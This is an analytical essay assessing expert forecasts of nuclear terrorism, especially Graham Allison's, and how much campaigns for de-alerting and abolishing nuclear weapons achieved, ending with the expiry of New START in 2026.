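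In 2006 Matthew Bunn, a colleague of Allison's at Harvard, published a mathematical model that gave a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack over ten years, using inputs that seemed plausible. In 2008 a commission appointed by Congress and led by the senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent concluded that, unless the world acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. That forecast included chemical and biological weapons, so the absence of a nuclear explosion is not enough to show that it was wrong.

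The most widely quoted numbers came from *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). Senator Lugar sent questions to 132 experts and received 85 replies, including Allison's, Nunn's and Ashton Carter's. In one question, he asked for the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world within ten years. The average answer was 29.2 per cent and the median was 20 per cent.

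| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Period | Implied chance of no such event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham Allison, 2004 | Nuclear terrorist attack on America | Over 50% | Ten years | Under 50% |
| William Perry, 2004 | Nuclear terrorist attack | 50% | Six years | 50% |
| Lugar's experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack anywhere, by anyone | 29% average, 20% median | Ten years | 71% or 80% |
| Matthew Bunn, 2006 | Nuclear terrorist attack | 29% | Ten years | 71% |
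| Richard Garwin, 2007 | Nuclear explosion in an American or European city | 20% a year | Ten years, if the rate is constant | 11% |
| Graham and Talent's commission, 2008 | Terrorist use of any weapon of mass destruction | Over 50% | To the end of 2013 | Under 50% |

Allison often pointed out that Bunn's result matched the average in Lugar's survey. The match is a coincidence, because Bunn estimated the risk of nuclear terrorism alone, while Lugar's question also covered an attack by a government, which a fifth of the experts thought more likely than one by terrorists.

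The average also obscures how much the experts disagreed. Their answers ranged from zero to 100 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 26 points. Scouras observes in *Framing the Questions* that most of them must have been wrong, whatever the true figure was. Lugar himself warned that this was not a scientific poll, but others cited the number without the warning. In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) collected works that cited the survey and classified their attitudes to it. Of the first 15 on their list, all from 2005, they rated one as negative, two as questioning and 12 as positive, including a master's thesis on measuring radioactivity in people's lungs.

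The negative one was a column by Carl Bialik in The Wall Street Journal, who argued that arms experts have a natural bias towards overstating risk because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable and helps them get funding. Nearly four-fifths of Lugar's experts wanted their own country to spend more on stopping the spread of weapons, and none wanted it to spend less. This doesn't prove bias, because people who think a danger is large will also want to spend more on it.

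The answers to another of Lugar's questions are better evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. They expected four more countries to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years, by both the average and the median answer. Only North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006, could be counted. These experts knew more about governments than about terrorist cells, so there is little reason to think they were better at forecasting terrorism.

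Some readers made the opposite mistake and treated the estimates as predictions that attacks would happen. In December 2009 a writer at Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog for specialists, remarked that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid. The highest of those estimates was an average of 27 per cent, for a radioactive "dirty bomb" that affected much of a city, and even if that estimate was right, the attack would probably not happen.

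Few specialists at the time would have called the risk small. At a conference sponsored by the Los Alamos laboratory in early 2005, the journalist Steve Coll asked roughly 60 weapons scientists and terrorism experts which of them put the chance of a nuclear bomb attack on American soil in the next several decades below 5 per cent. Three or four raised their hands.

### What governments did in the meantime

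During the 2004 election, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, co-chaired by Nunn, campaigned to make nuclear terrorism a public issue, and Nunn called Allison's book "essential reading". The investor Warren Buffett said it was the most important book on the subject. He also stopped his insurance companies from covering nuclear terrorism, though an insurer might refuse to cover even an unlikely attack, because one claim could ruin it. In the first presidential debate, John Kerry named nuclear terrorism as the gravest threat to American security, and George W. Bush gave a similar answer about weapons of mass destruction.

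Barack Obama then held four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, with leaders from more than 50 countries. Allison explains that the summits worked by setting deadlines. Each leader had to report progress in front of the others, so officials at home had to have something ready by then. Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, announced the removal of his country's uranium at the 2012 summit, after foreign governments had offered inducements and applied pressure.

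Allison counts 52 states with weapons-usable material in 1991, 38 in 2009 and 24 in 2016. States gave up their material more than twice as fast after the summits began, which is reasonable evidence that the summits made a difference. But the count is a poor measure of the remaining danger, because a country with one research reactor counts as much as Russia. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2016 security index put India and Pakistan among the four countries where nuclear material was least secure, and both were still making more of it.

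Other precautions were independent of the summits. Since 2004, operators had closed more than 50 civilian research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium or had converted them to safer fuel. American ports had installed 1,300 radiation detectors since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and American forces had killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders.

Allison's contribution is hard to establish. He notes that Obama read the book as a young senator, but Obama had also toured Russian nuclear sites with Lugar and may have needed no persuading. Allison does not claim credit for the summits. He complains that their success "has largely gone unnoticed", as one would expect from the preparedness paradox.

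### Allison's defence

Allison bet on the forecast, staking $51 against $49 from each of several sceptical colleagues that an act of nuclear terrorism would occur before the end of 2014. Those stakes are fair if the probability is 51 per cent. He lost all the bets and wrote that he was happy to have lost.

In his 2018 article, subtitled *Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?*, Allison asks whether the estimate had been wrong. He admits a wide gap between what terrorism analysts had expected since 2001 and "the brute facts". Falling trees and other objects had killed 100 times more Americans at home than terrorists had. He suggests that terrorists had plenty of motive and opportunity but lacked organisational skill, and he doubts that analysts understand the problem well.

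He nevertheless stands by the number. He compares it to a coin weighted to land heads 51 per cent of the time. A single tails would reveal little about the weighting, because it happens in 49 tosses out of 100, and two tails in a row would happen about one time in four. He writes that showing statistically that the estimate was wrong would take "a lifetime of successive decades" without an attack.

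Allison also explains how an attack could be both inevitable and preventable, using an argument he credits to Buffett. If the chance of an attack is 10 per cent every year, the chance of getting through 50 years without one is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5 per cent, so an attack is close to certain. If governments lower the yearly chance to 1 per cent, the chance of no attack in 50 years rises to 60.5 per cent. The arithmetic is correct and shows that the two claims are consistent, which some reviewers had doubted. It is not evidence that the yearly chance was ever 10 per cent, a figure Allison uses only as an illustration.

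Allison then weighed what had lowered the risk since 2004 against what had raised it, including North Korea's growing arsenal and the collapse of cooperation with Russia. He put the odds of an attack somewhere in the world before the end of 2024 at 51 per cent or higher, and called this new forecast "the second flip of the coin". No attack occurred in that period. Because he was assessing the risk as of late 2017, when three years of the new decade had already passed without an attack, his forecast implied a risk of nearly 10 per cent a year over the remaining seven years, compared with about 7 per cent a year for the original forecast.

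The article concedes that its author may have "slipped from analysis to advocacy", but argues that it hardly matters whether the odds are 51 per cent or 15, because an attack would be devastating and the precautions are cheap. That is a good reason to lock up uranium, but a weaker one for being relaxed about the exact odds, since governments have other dangers to spend money on. Edieal Pinker, in a 2005 paper that Baxter and colleagues quote, noted that most of Lugar's experts had answered between 10 and 50 per cent, and that odds of 50 per cent would justify five times as much defensive spending as odds of 10 per cent.

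### Testing the forecast with numbers

Allison is right that one decade without a nuclear terrorist attack can't refute an estimate of 51 per cent. The usual statistical standard rejects an estimate if the observed result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance were the estimate correct, and that would take five such decades. But people deciding whom to believe need to compare the estimate with a rival one.

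A sceptic who in 2004 put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent a decade would have given a decade without one a 95 per cent chance, while Allison gave it 49 per cent. The first decade without an attack therefore favours the sceptic by about 1.9 to 1 (0.95 divided by 0.49), and the second brings the total to about 3.8 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally credible in 2004 should by the end of 2024 have given the sceptic about a 79 per cent chance of being the better forecaster. Someone who had trusted Allison four times as much as the sceptic should have been roughly undecided.

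This is moderate evidence against Allison. If the 1995 warning counts as a forecast of even odds over five years, which is a generous reading of "every reason to anticipate", the total rises to more than 7 to 1 against him.

The same method applies to the other forecasts. Ten years without an attack favour the sceptic over Garwin by almost 9 to 1, so Garwin's estimate was very probably much too high. They favour the sceptic over Bunn's 29 per cent by only 1.3 to 1, which is almost no evidence. They are also weak evidence of how low the true risk was. Even 20 years without an attack would favour a forecast of zero risk over the sceptic's 5 per cent by only 1.1 to 1.

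This comparison assumes that Allison's 51 per cent applied to the world as it turned out, but his 2004 forecast held only "on the current path". If governments left that path, the comparison has to use the risk he would have expected after the new precautions. If those precautions had halved the yearly risk, he would have given a quiet decade a 70 per cent chance, and the sceptic's advantage falls from 1.9 to 1.4. If they had cut the yearly risk to a tenth, as in his own illustration, his figure rises to 93 per cent and the advantage disappears, because both would then have expected a quiet decade.

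How much the condition excuses the forecast depends on the condition's meaning, which was never fixed. In 2008 Allison described governments "doing no more and no less than they are doing today", but no government keeps its policies unchanged for ten years. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Graham T. Allison* summarised the thesis as an attack being inevitable "if no improvements were made" in securing bombs and material. Read literally, that forecast would no longer apply after any improvement, even one new fence. The 2018 article has the most reasonable version of the condition, "absent significant additional preventive actions", and there were many such actions after 2004.

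Allison's own bets and statements make the excuse harder to accept. As he describes the bets, he would have owed the money whatever precautions governments took. He also did not believe that the precautions had lowered the overall risk. In 2008 he told an interviewer for AAPSS, an American academy of social scientists, that the risk of a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States was greater than it had been on 11 September 2001. Ten years later he wrote that "we have been running faster" but "also been falling further behind". If the risk had stayed above 50 per cent a decade despite the precautions, the world was mainly lucky. Yet he wrote in the same article that Americans and others had "prevented the future we feared". Their work may have stopped the risk from rising higher, but that would not explain why no attack happened.

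The forecast for 2024 is a cleaner test because it accounted for the earlier precautions and had no condition attached. Allison listed three urgent steps to reduce the danger, including reviving nuclear cooperation with Russia and keeping the limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States left the Iran agreement in May 2018, and relations with Russia became much worse. By his reasoning, the danger after 2018 was greater than he had assumed, but there was still no attack.

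### Whether terrorists could have built a bomb

Mueller thinks the prevention mattered little because terrorists were never likely to succeed. In *Atomic Obsession* (2009), he calls the likelihood that they could build or acquire a bomb "vanishingly small" and doubts that any loose nukes exist. He writes in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that most experts think terrorists would have to make a bomb from stolen uranium or plutonium, which would mean overcoming a long series of hurdles. In a 2008 paper, he listed 20 of these hurdles and put the chance of overcoming them all at less than one in a million.

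The result depends heavily on the chance of success assumed for each step. If a group has an even chance at each of 20 independent steps, its chance of succeeding at all of them is just under one in a million. If the chance at each step is 90 per cent, the overall chance is about one in eight. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, since a group able to steal uranium without getting caught is probably better than most at smuggling it. Mueller's list shows how many steps must succeed, but nobody knows the chances well enough to calculate a reliable overall probability from it.

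Allison made a similar objection in his 2009 reply. He argued that some steps on Mueller's list must be complete before a group tries to obtain material, so they should not lower the odds of success once an attempt has begun. Others are unnecessary, such as having a skilled team waiting in the target country. Mueller also assumed that the owners would notice and report a theft, but in 18 documented cases of trafficking in bomb material, nobody had reported the seized material missing.

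Allison had strong evidence of motive for one group. Osama bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction "a religious duty" and had met two Pakistani nuclear scientists to discuss them. To argue that terrorists could build a bomb, Allison cited an experiment that began when Joe Biden, then a senator, asked the three American weapons laboratories whether they could make a crude bomb if they already had the nuclear material. They built the device from parts that anyone could buy, without breaking any law. This shows that the parts are easy to get, but the builders were among the best weapons engineers in the world. To argue that terrorists could deliver a bomb, Allison pointed out that the authorities seized only about 13 per cent of the cocaine passing through Mexico towards the United States.

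Nuclear material was the hardest thing to obtain, and the evidence on this point favours the sceptics. James Moore, an analyst at Canada's defence department, added up the 18 known trafficking cases from 1993 to 2004 in an essay on Allison's book and a similar one. They involved 8.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and less than 0.4 kilograms of plutonium. The simplest kind of bomb needs 40 to 50 kilograms of uranium, about five times the amount in all those cases combined.

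Allison answers that nobody had noticed these thefts until the police seized the material, so other thefts may have gone unnoticed. The number of seizures therefore can't rule out a larger trade. But an undetected supply large enough for a bomb becomes less plausible with each decade in which no buyer uses it.

Moore agreed with Allison that the danger justified urgent work to secure uranium. He objected to the exaggeration because he thought it encouraged extreme policies, such as warrantless wiretapping and preventive war, and distracted from the dull work of guarding nuclear material. Mueller went further and blamed the fear of nuclear weapons for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Allison, who also opposed the war, replied that this fear had played no significant part in Bush's decision.

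Allison and Mueller also disagree about an older forecast, President John F. Kennedy's statement in the 1960s that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Mueller treats this as a typical false alarm. Allison calls it a warning that worked, because it led to the treaty under which 184 countries have given up nuclear weapons. He counted "eight and one half" nuclear states in 2009, with North Korea as the half. Mueller replies that most governments never much wanted the weapons, which are costly and alarm the neighbours, so any success in stopping their spread was modest and might well have happened anyway.

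The absence of a nuclear terrorist attack since 2004 fits Mueller's account better than Allison's. It doesn't show that the risk was one in a million, or whether such an attack was always beyond terrorists or became so because of better locks and the pursuit of al-Qaeda. The most defensible view, close to Moore's, is that the baseline risk was real but well below even odds.

### Allison's reputation afterwards

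Allison's first missed deadline did him little visible harm. In March 2018, more than three years after he lost the bets, he was the guest expert at the 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The Nuclear Threat in an Age of Terrorism* (2018). Two months later, the journal of the US National Defense University published his defence of the forecast. He was still a professor at Harvard and had a new book out on the risk of war between the United States and China. The museum event and the journal article were invitations from people in his own field, so they are better evidence of his professional standing than of public opinion of him.

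Specialists still cite both Allison and Mueller. A reading list from Nuclear Policy 101 includes the opening pages of Allison's book and a chapter's worth of Mueller's. About two decades after the 2001 attacks, Scouras, who works at a Johns Hopkins laboratory, classed Allison's estimate, along with Perry's and Garwin's, as a subjective judgement with no formal analysis behind it. He classed Mueller's and Bunn's as based on a specific analysis, but considered all of them questionable. His criticism of Allison is about method, so it would be just as valid if an attack had occurred.

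The harshest treatment came from outside the field. Mueller's list of terrorism predictions includes both of Allison's, from 1995 and 2004, and the libertarian magazine Reason introduced the list as "a litany of failed forecasts" in *Remember When 2,000 to 5,000 Al Qaeda Operatives Had Supposedly Infiltrated America?*. The list is a good record of how alarmed people were, but it can't be used to score the forecasters because it mixes forecasts that had deadlines with vague warnings and even bin Laden's threats.

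Being on such a long list may have protected Allison's reputation. Cabinet members, intelligence officials and Nobel laureates had been alarmed too, and a profession is unlikely to disown one member for a mistake that most of the others shared. It also helped that everyone was glad he was wrong. Nearly all of this evidence comes from before the end of 2024, so it shows that an expert's reputation can survive one failed forecast of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence that a reputation can survive two.

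## The campaigns to take missiles off alert and abolish nuclear weapons

Graham Allison feared that terrorists would obtain a nuclear bomb, but the campaigners for abolition and de-alerting worried more about the bombs governments already had. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and Russia lost their main reason to fight each other, yet both kept thousands of warheads on missiles that crews could launch within minutes.

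They did so because of a policy called launch on warning, under which a government that detects an attack fires its missiles before the incoming ones can destroy them. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take half that. In that time, satellites and radars must detect the attack, officers must decide whether the signal is real, and the president, who can't call a missile back after launch, must choose what to do, probably in less than ten minutes.

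William Perry, later the US defense secretary, had seen the first part of that process fail in November 1979, when he ran the Pentagon's weapons research. A watch officer woke him to report that the warning computers showed 200 Soviet missiles in flight. Harris and Bender (2017), in *Bill Perry is Terrified. Why Aren't You*, write that the officer already knew it was an error and wanted help explaining it. The cause was a training tape that someone had left in the computer.

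The false alarm that campaigners cite most often came after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when scientists in Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Norway had told Russia about the rocket weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew. The episode is good evidence that the warning system could fail in peacetime, but weaker evidence that Russia nearly fired, since relations were friendly and a single missile would have been a strange way to start a war. Some specialists on Russia's nuclear forces doubt that Yeltsin ever considered launching.

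### Bruce Blair and de-alerting

Bruce Blair did more than anyone else to make launch on warning a public issue. In the early 1970s he was an Air Force launch officer in Montana, working 24-hour shifts in a bunker that controlled ten nuclear missiles. He later studied how the United States would command its forces in a nuclear war, and in the 1980s he led a review of the subject for Congress's technology office. The Pentagon decided his draft was too sensitive for Congress to consider, and seized and shredded every copy, according to Princeton University's *Bruce G. Blair, acclaimed expert on the risks of nuclear war* (2020).

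Blair proposed making a quick launch physically impossible. Crews could store warheads away from their missiles, remove parts of the guidance systems, or pin open the switches that ignite the motors. Preparing a launch would then take hours or weeks, depending on the method, so a false alarm would be over long before anyone could act on it. Blair published a plan for this in 1995, and in 1999 he won a fellowship partly for what the MacArthur Foundation's *Bruce G. Blair* calls "compelling alternative proposals".

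The largest act of de-alerting came before any of this, in September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older land-based missiles off alert and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar orders for about 500 Soviet missiles. Both acted without a treaty. In 1994 Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but Blair pointed out that crews could restore the targets in seconds.

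Opponents of de-alerting argued that it could make a crisis more dangerous. If each side feared that the other was putting warheads back on its missiles, both would hurry to do the same, and whoever finished first might be tempted to strike. This objection is strongest if every missile is off alert and much weaker if each side keeps some submarines hidden at sea, because the country that finished first would still expect retaliation. Barack Obama's administration reviewed the question in 2010 and kept the missiles on alert.

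As the two arsenals shrank, the number of warheads ready for quick launch also fell, to roughly 2,000 today. But launch on warning was still policy in both countries when Blair died in July 2020. His research gave officials and the public a much clearer idea of how an accidental war could start, but there is little evidence that it changed how either country would respond to an alarm.

### Scientists, a general and a writer

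The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when it became clear that Germany would not have an atomic bomb. He was the only scientist to do so, according to Scientific American's *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*. In 1957 he co-founded the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could discuss weapons in private. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. France was testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific that autumn, and the chairman of the Nobel committee said the award was partly a protest against such tests.

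Historians often credit the Pugwash meetings with helping to bring about the partial test ban of 1963, but private conversations leave few records of who persuaded whom. A later effort by scientists to end underground tests is easier to trace. Three of its leaders, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, describe it in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026).

Opponents of a complete test ban claimed that the Soviet Union could hide an explosion by setting it off in a deep cavern, which would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place seismometers around both countries' test sites. The instruments recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used, which made small explosions easier to tell from earthquakes. A month after the Americans reached Kazakhstan, the House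 of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate did not agree until 1992, and President Bush signed a moratorium into law that October. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996. It has never taken effect because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Even so, every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

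The three physicists are judging their own work, and their project depended on Gorbachev, who had already stopped Soviet tests and wanted the Americans to join him. But their account is more convincing than most claims of this kind because it includes dates, a specific objection that the measurements helped to answer, and a law that a reluctant president had to sign.

General Lee Butler had more direct power over nuclear weapons than any other campaigner. From 1991 he led the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, and then the command that replaced it. He took the bombers off alert on Bush's orders and cut the list of Soviet targets by about three-quarters. He retired in 1994 and two years later called for the abolition of nuclear weapons. About 60 retired generals and admirals from 17 countries signed a statement in support, but the Clinton administration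 did not adopt the goal. Butler's contribution is clearest in his years in command, before he became a campaigner.

Jonathan Schell's only means of influence was his writing. *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) argued that a nuclear war could end human life. It appeared as the movement to freeze the arms race was growing, and that June about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze. Schell's next book, *The Abolition*, accepted the objection that nobody can disinvent the bomb and based a plan on it. Countries would destroy their weapons but keep the knowledge and factories to make new ones, so that a country thinking of cheating would know that others could soon rearm. *Struggling with The Bomb* (Ford, 2025) criticizes the disarmament movement but calls this idea of "weaponless deterrence" thoughtful. The idea is open to the same objection as de-alerting, that a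 crisis could start a race to rearm.

Schell also made something close to a forecast. In a passage that Mueller (2018) quotes, he wrote that people would soon either "sink into the final coma" or rise up and get rid of nuclear weapons. More than 40 years later, neither has happened, so he was wrong about how long the world could live with the weapons. But because he described a choice and gave no date, we can infer little from the passage about how high he thought the yearly risk was.

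### The 2007 article and Global Zero

On 4 January 2007 the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, with Perry and the former senator Sam Nunn, called for a world free of nuclear weapons in an article in The Wall Street Journal. Paul Nitze, who had helped to design American Cold War strategy, had made a similar appeal in 1999, aged 92, but hardly anyone noticed. *Disarmament Redux* (Scoblic, 2008) attributes the greater attention the 2007 article received to the four men's experience and the respect they had in both parties. Officials had long avoided the subject of abolition, and the four men made it respectable.

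The article also proposed practical steps, which makes it easier to judge than most calls for abolition.

| Step proposed in 2007 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Change how weapons are deployed, to give leaders more warning time | Launch on warning remains |
| Keep cutting the forces of every nuclear-armed country | The United States and Russia made cuts, but their treaty has expired and China is building more |
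| Eliminate short-range weapons designed for forward deployment | Both countries keep them, and Russia says it has moved some to Belarus |
| Work with the Senate to ratify the ban on all tests | The United States has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| Secure all weapons and bomb material | Many countries gave up their material, especially around the nuclear security summits |
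| Stop making bomb material throughout the world | No treaty, and India and Pakistan have continued |

The clearest success was in securing material, which governments could support without believing in abolition.

Blair tried to turn the new interest into a movement. In 2008 he helped to found Global Zero, which recruited almost 300 former senior officials from dozens of countries. Under its four-stage plan, the United States and Russia would cut to 1,000 warheads each, and then to 500. All nuclear-armed countries would then negotiate a treaty, and finally dismantle the last weapons by 2030. The final stage was due to start in 2024, but the first is still incomplete. In 2012 a Global Zero commission that included the former senator Chuck Hagel recommended taking all American weapons off immediate alert. The missiles stayed on alert after Hagel became defense secretary the next year.

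Obama adopted the goal in Prague in April 2009, when he committed the United States to seek "the peace and security of a world without nuclear weapons". The speech helped him win that year's Nobel Peace Prize. In 2010 he signed the New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The campaigners had helped to produce both the treaty and a president who shared their aim. But to win Republican votes for the treaty in the Senate, Obama also backed a programme to replace America's ageing missiles, submarines and bombers with weapons meant to last for most of the century. The cost is now approaching $2 trillion, according to *Speaking Out on the Insanity of Nuclear Weapons* (Hughes and Kuznick, 2026).

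### Whether the campaigns reduced the arsenals

The world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,500 now. Von Hippel and colleagues credit Gorbachev with making the cuts possible, and write that they themselves helped "along with many others".

Ford, a senior arms control official in the first Trump administration, thinks scholars sympathetic to the movement have greatly overstated its influence. He believes the cuts came because the Cold War was ending, and that American presidents got the best agreements when they resisted the protesters and negotiated from strength. He adds that protest had little effect on dictators, so it pressured only one side.

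Ford's account mostly fits the dates. Protest in the West peaked in the early 1980s, but the United States still had about 22,000 warheads at the end of the Cold War, and the steepest cuts came when the Soviet threat disappeared and the protests had subsided. His account explains the test ban less well, since Congress imposed it on a president who did not want it. It also doesn't explain why Gorbachev, some of whose advisers had spent years talking to Western scientists, was willing to stop testing and cut his forces. Ford credits a Western campaign, which Moscow encouraged, with persuading Jimmy Carter to cancel the neutron bomb. If campaigners could change policy in a way Ford regrets, they could presumably change it in other ways too.

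Egeland (2020) argues in *Who stole disarmament?* that governments were never on the way to abolition in the late 1980s and 1990s, although many supporters of disarmament remember the period that way and want to return to it. In Egeland's account, governments removed weapons they no longer needed and justified keeping the rest as insurance against an uncertain future. If Egeland is right, the campaigners deserve some credit for a smaller arsenal but very little for progress towards zero.

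### How the subject lost attention and money

After the Cold War most people stopped thinking about nuclear war, and Perry had expected to do the same. As defense secretary in the 1990s he helped his Russian counterpart blow up missile silos and plant sunflowers in their place, and he believed the danger was over. By 2017, aged 89, he was calling himself "a prophet of doom". Harris and Bender describe him speaking in half-empty hearing rooms in Congress, recording online lectures with his granddaughter's help, and answering questions on Reddit, where some people confused him with an American football player of the same name.

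Funding also declined. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest American charities, had spent $460 million on nuclear security over three decades, and then spent another $100 million between 2015 and 2020, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. It estimated that it provided about 45 per cent of philanthropic money for independent groups in the field. In early 2021 it announced that it would leave the field by the end of 2023, after $30 million in final grants.

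Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, three of the foundation's staff, write in *Hard choices and inspiring creativity* that it left because it "did not see a line of sight" to its goals in the time it had allowed. One of those goals, set in 2015, was to end production of weapons-usable material and eliminate all stocks of it by 2025. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* notes that the foundation had found significant evidence of its grantees' impact in many areas, and asks why it left instead of choosing a more realistic goal. The association had a financial interest, since MacArthur supplied $400,000 of its $1.6 million annual budget. But the criticism is fair, because no charity could have eliminated the world's bomb material in ten years.

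Unlike the public, which lost interest because the problem seemed to be solved, the foundation left because its goal seemed out of reach. Its departure was therefore not an example of the preparedness paradox.

Estimates of the lost funding vary. Toma (2022) estimated a gap of about $5 million a year after MacArthur's departure, allowing for new funders. Yearly totals in a forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, fell much further, from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. These totals may exaggerate the decline because foundations often award several years' money at once, and most of the decline came before MacArthur's announcement. A group of funders that includes Carnegie Corporation of New York and Longview Philanthropy has since provided some money, including $650,000 for a project on whether deterrence can be restored after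 it fails.

### How the campaigners were remembered

Blair's colleagues praised him without reservation. Alexander Glaser, who worked with him at Princeton, said it would be hard to find anyone in their community with "a greater impact on reducing the risks from nuclear weapons". Sharon Weiner, another Princeton colleague, said that Blair's persistence had driven parts of the nuclear establishment crazy, and that everyone would be safer if they had listened to him instead. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *In Remembrance of Bruce Blair* (2020) says that few people outside government had as much influence on security thinking and behaviour as Blair did.

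Weiner's remark is hard to reconcile with Glaser's. If officials did not listen, Blair's impact on the risk must have been smaller than his impact on the debate. Princeton's obituary records both the praise and the fact that the policies he opposed remained in place. He was not well known outside his profession. Power's *A Warrior for Nuclear Peace Dies But His Message Reverberates* calls him one of the "great unsung heroes" of the nuclear age. The New York Times did publish an obituary, however, and the US National Park Service, which looks after a former missile site in South Dakota, has a web page about him.

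Schell died in March 2014, aged 70. His obituaries discussed his reporting from Vietnam as well as *The Fate of the Earth*, and credited the book with rallying ordinary people to disarmament. The crowds of 1982 make this effect on readers plausible. Few people criticised Schell for warning of a catastrophe that hadn't happened, perhaps because the weapons he had written about still existed.

Perry's case is unusual because he had a distinguished career to protect. Harris and Bender describe colleagues who had thought of him as the calmest person in the room and were surprised to see him leading a crusade, but none of them suggested that he had lost his judgement. Their long profile does not mention his 2004 estimate of even odds on nuclear terrorism. By 2017 he was more careful, saying that a nuclear catastrophe was not probable "anytime in the foreseeable future" but that people had to take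 it seriously because its consequences would be so great.

Hughes and Kuznick complain that officials tend to speak out only when they can no longer do anything about the problem. Robert McNamara, defense secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, called for the near elimination of nuclear weapons towards the end of his life. Butler and Perry also spoke out after leaving office. People listened to them because of their experience, but they no longer had the power to act on what they said.

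The Nobel committee has given the campaigners the most credit. In 2017 it awarded the Peace Prize to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which had helped persuade 122 countries, none of them nuclear-armed, to adopt a treaty banning the weapons. In 2024 the prize went to Nihon Hidankyo, an organisation of survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Abolition, the campaigners' main goal, is no closer. The committee is therefore rewarding effort and moral example, and probably hoping to help, so the prizes are poor evidence that the campaigns lowered the risk.

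There is no well-known systematic study of how these campaigners' reputations changed over time. Egeland's article is about how people remember the cause and does not measure what they think of Blair or Schell. Most of the available judgements come from friends, colleagues and fellow campaigners.

### Stanislav Petrov

Stanislav Petrov never campaigned, but he is much better known than most of those who did. On the night of 26 September 1983, Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

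The Soviet authorities kept the incident secret and reprimanded Petrov for failing to fill in his log. After his former commander described it in the 1990s, journalists found him in a small flat outside Moscow. He received prizes in Germany and the United States and was the subject of a Danish film, *The Man Who Saved the World*. He died in May 2017, but newspapers did not learn of it until September, after a German friend telephoned to wish him a happy birthday.

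Petrov's contribution was real, but the film's title overstates it. He could not launch anything himself. Senior officers and the Soviet leader would still have had to believe the report and decide to fire, with nothing on the radars to support it. The admiration also reflects some outcome bias, since Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even, and the same decision would have looked like a disastrous mistake if the missiles had been real.

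Petrov's story is easy to tell because it has a date, a screen full of warnings and one person who had to choose. People can imagine what might have happened if he had chosen differently. Blair's years in the bunker are the most dramatic part of his biography, but they were uneventful. He wanted to create a system in which no officer would ever be in Petrov's position. If he had succeeded, there would have been no incident to make a film about, and nobody could have named the accident he had prevented.

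### Ukraine and the end of New START

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and three days later Vladimir Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert. Seven weeks before the invasion, Russia and the four other official nuclear powers had declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia stopped taking part in New START in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits.

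The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) pointed out in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that the two largest arsenals had no agreed limit for the first time in decades. They mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was no dialogue at all. It said Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Hughes and Kuznick could find only one US senator, Ed Markey, who had publicly urged the government to accept the offer. Markey had also sponsored the House measure against nuclear tests in 1986.

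On 19 November Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated the sentence about nuclear war. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Trump afterwards cast doubt on whether the United States would reduce its arsenal (Abdalla, *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision*, 2026).

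These events make the campaigners look right on one point, that the danger had not ended with the Cold War. They had said so all along, when most politicians and voters believed it was over. By 2014 Perry was warning of a new arms race. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, but this is not independent confirmation because the people who set the clock have long shared the campaigners' views.

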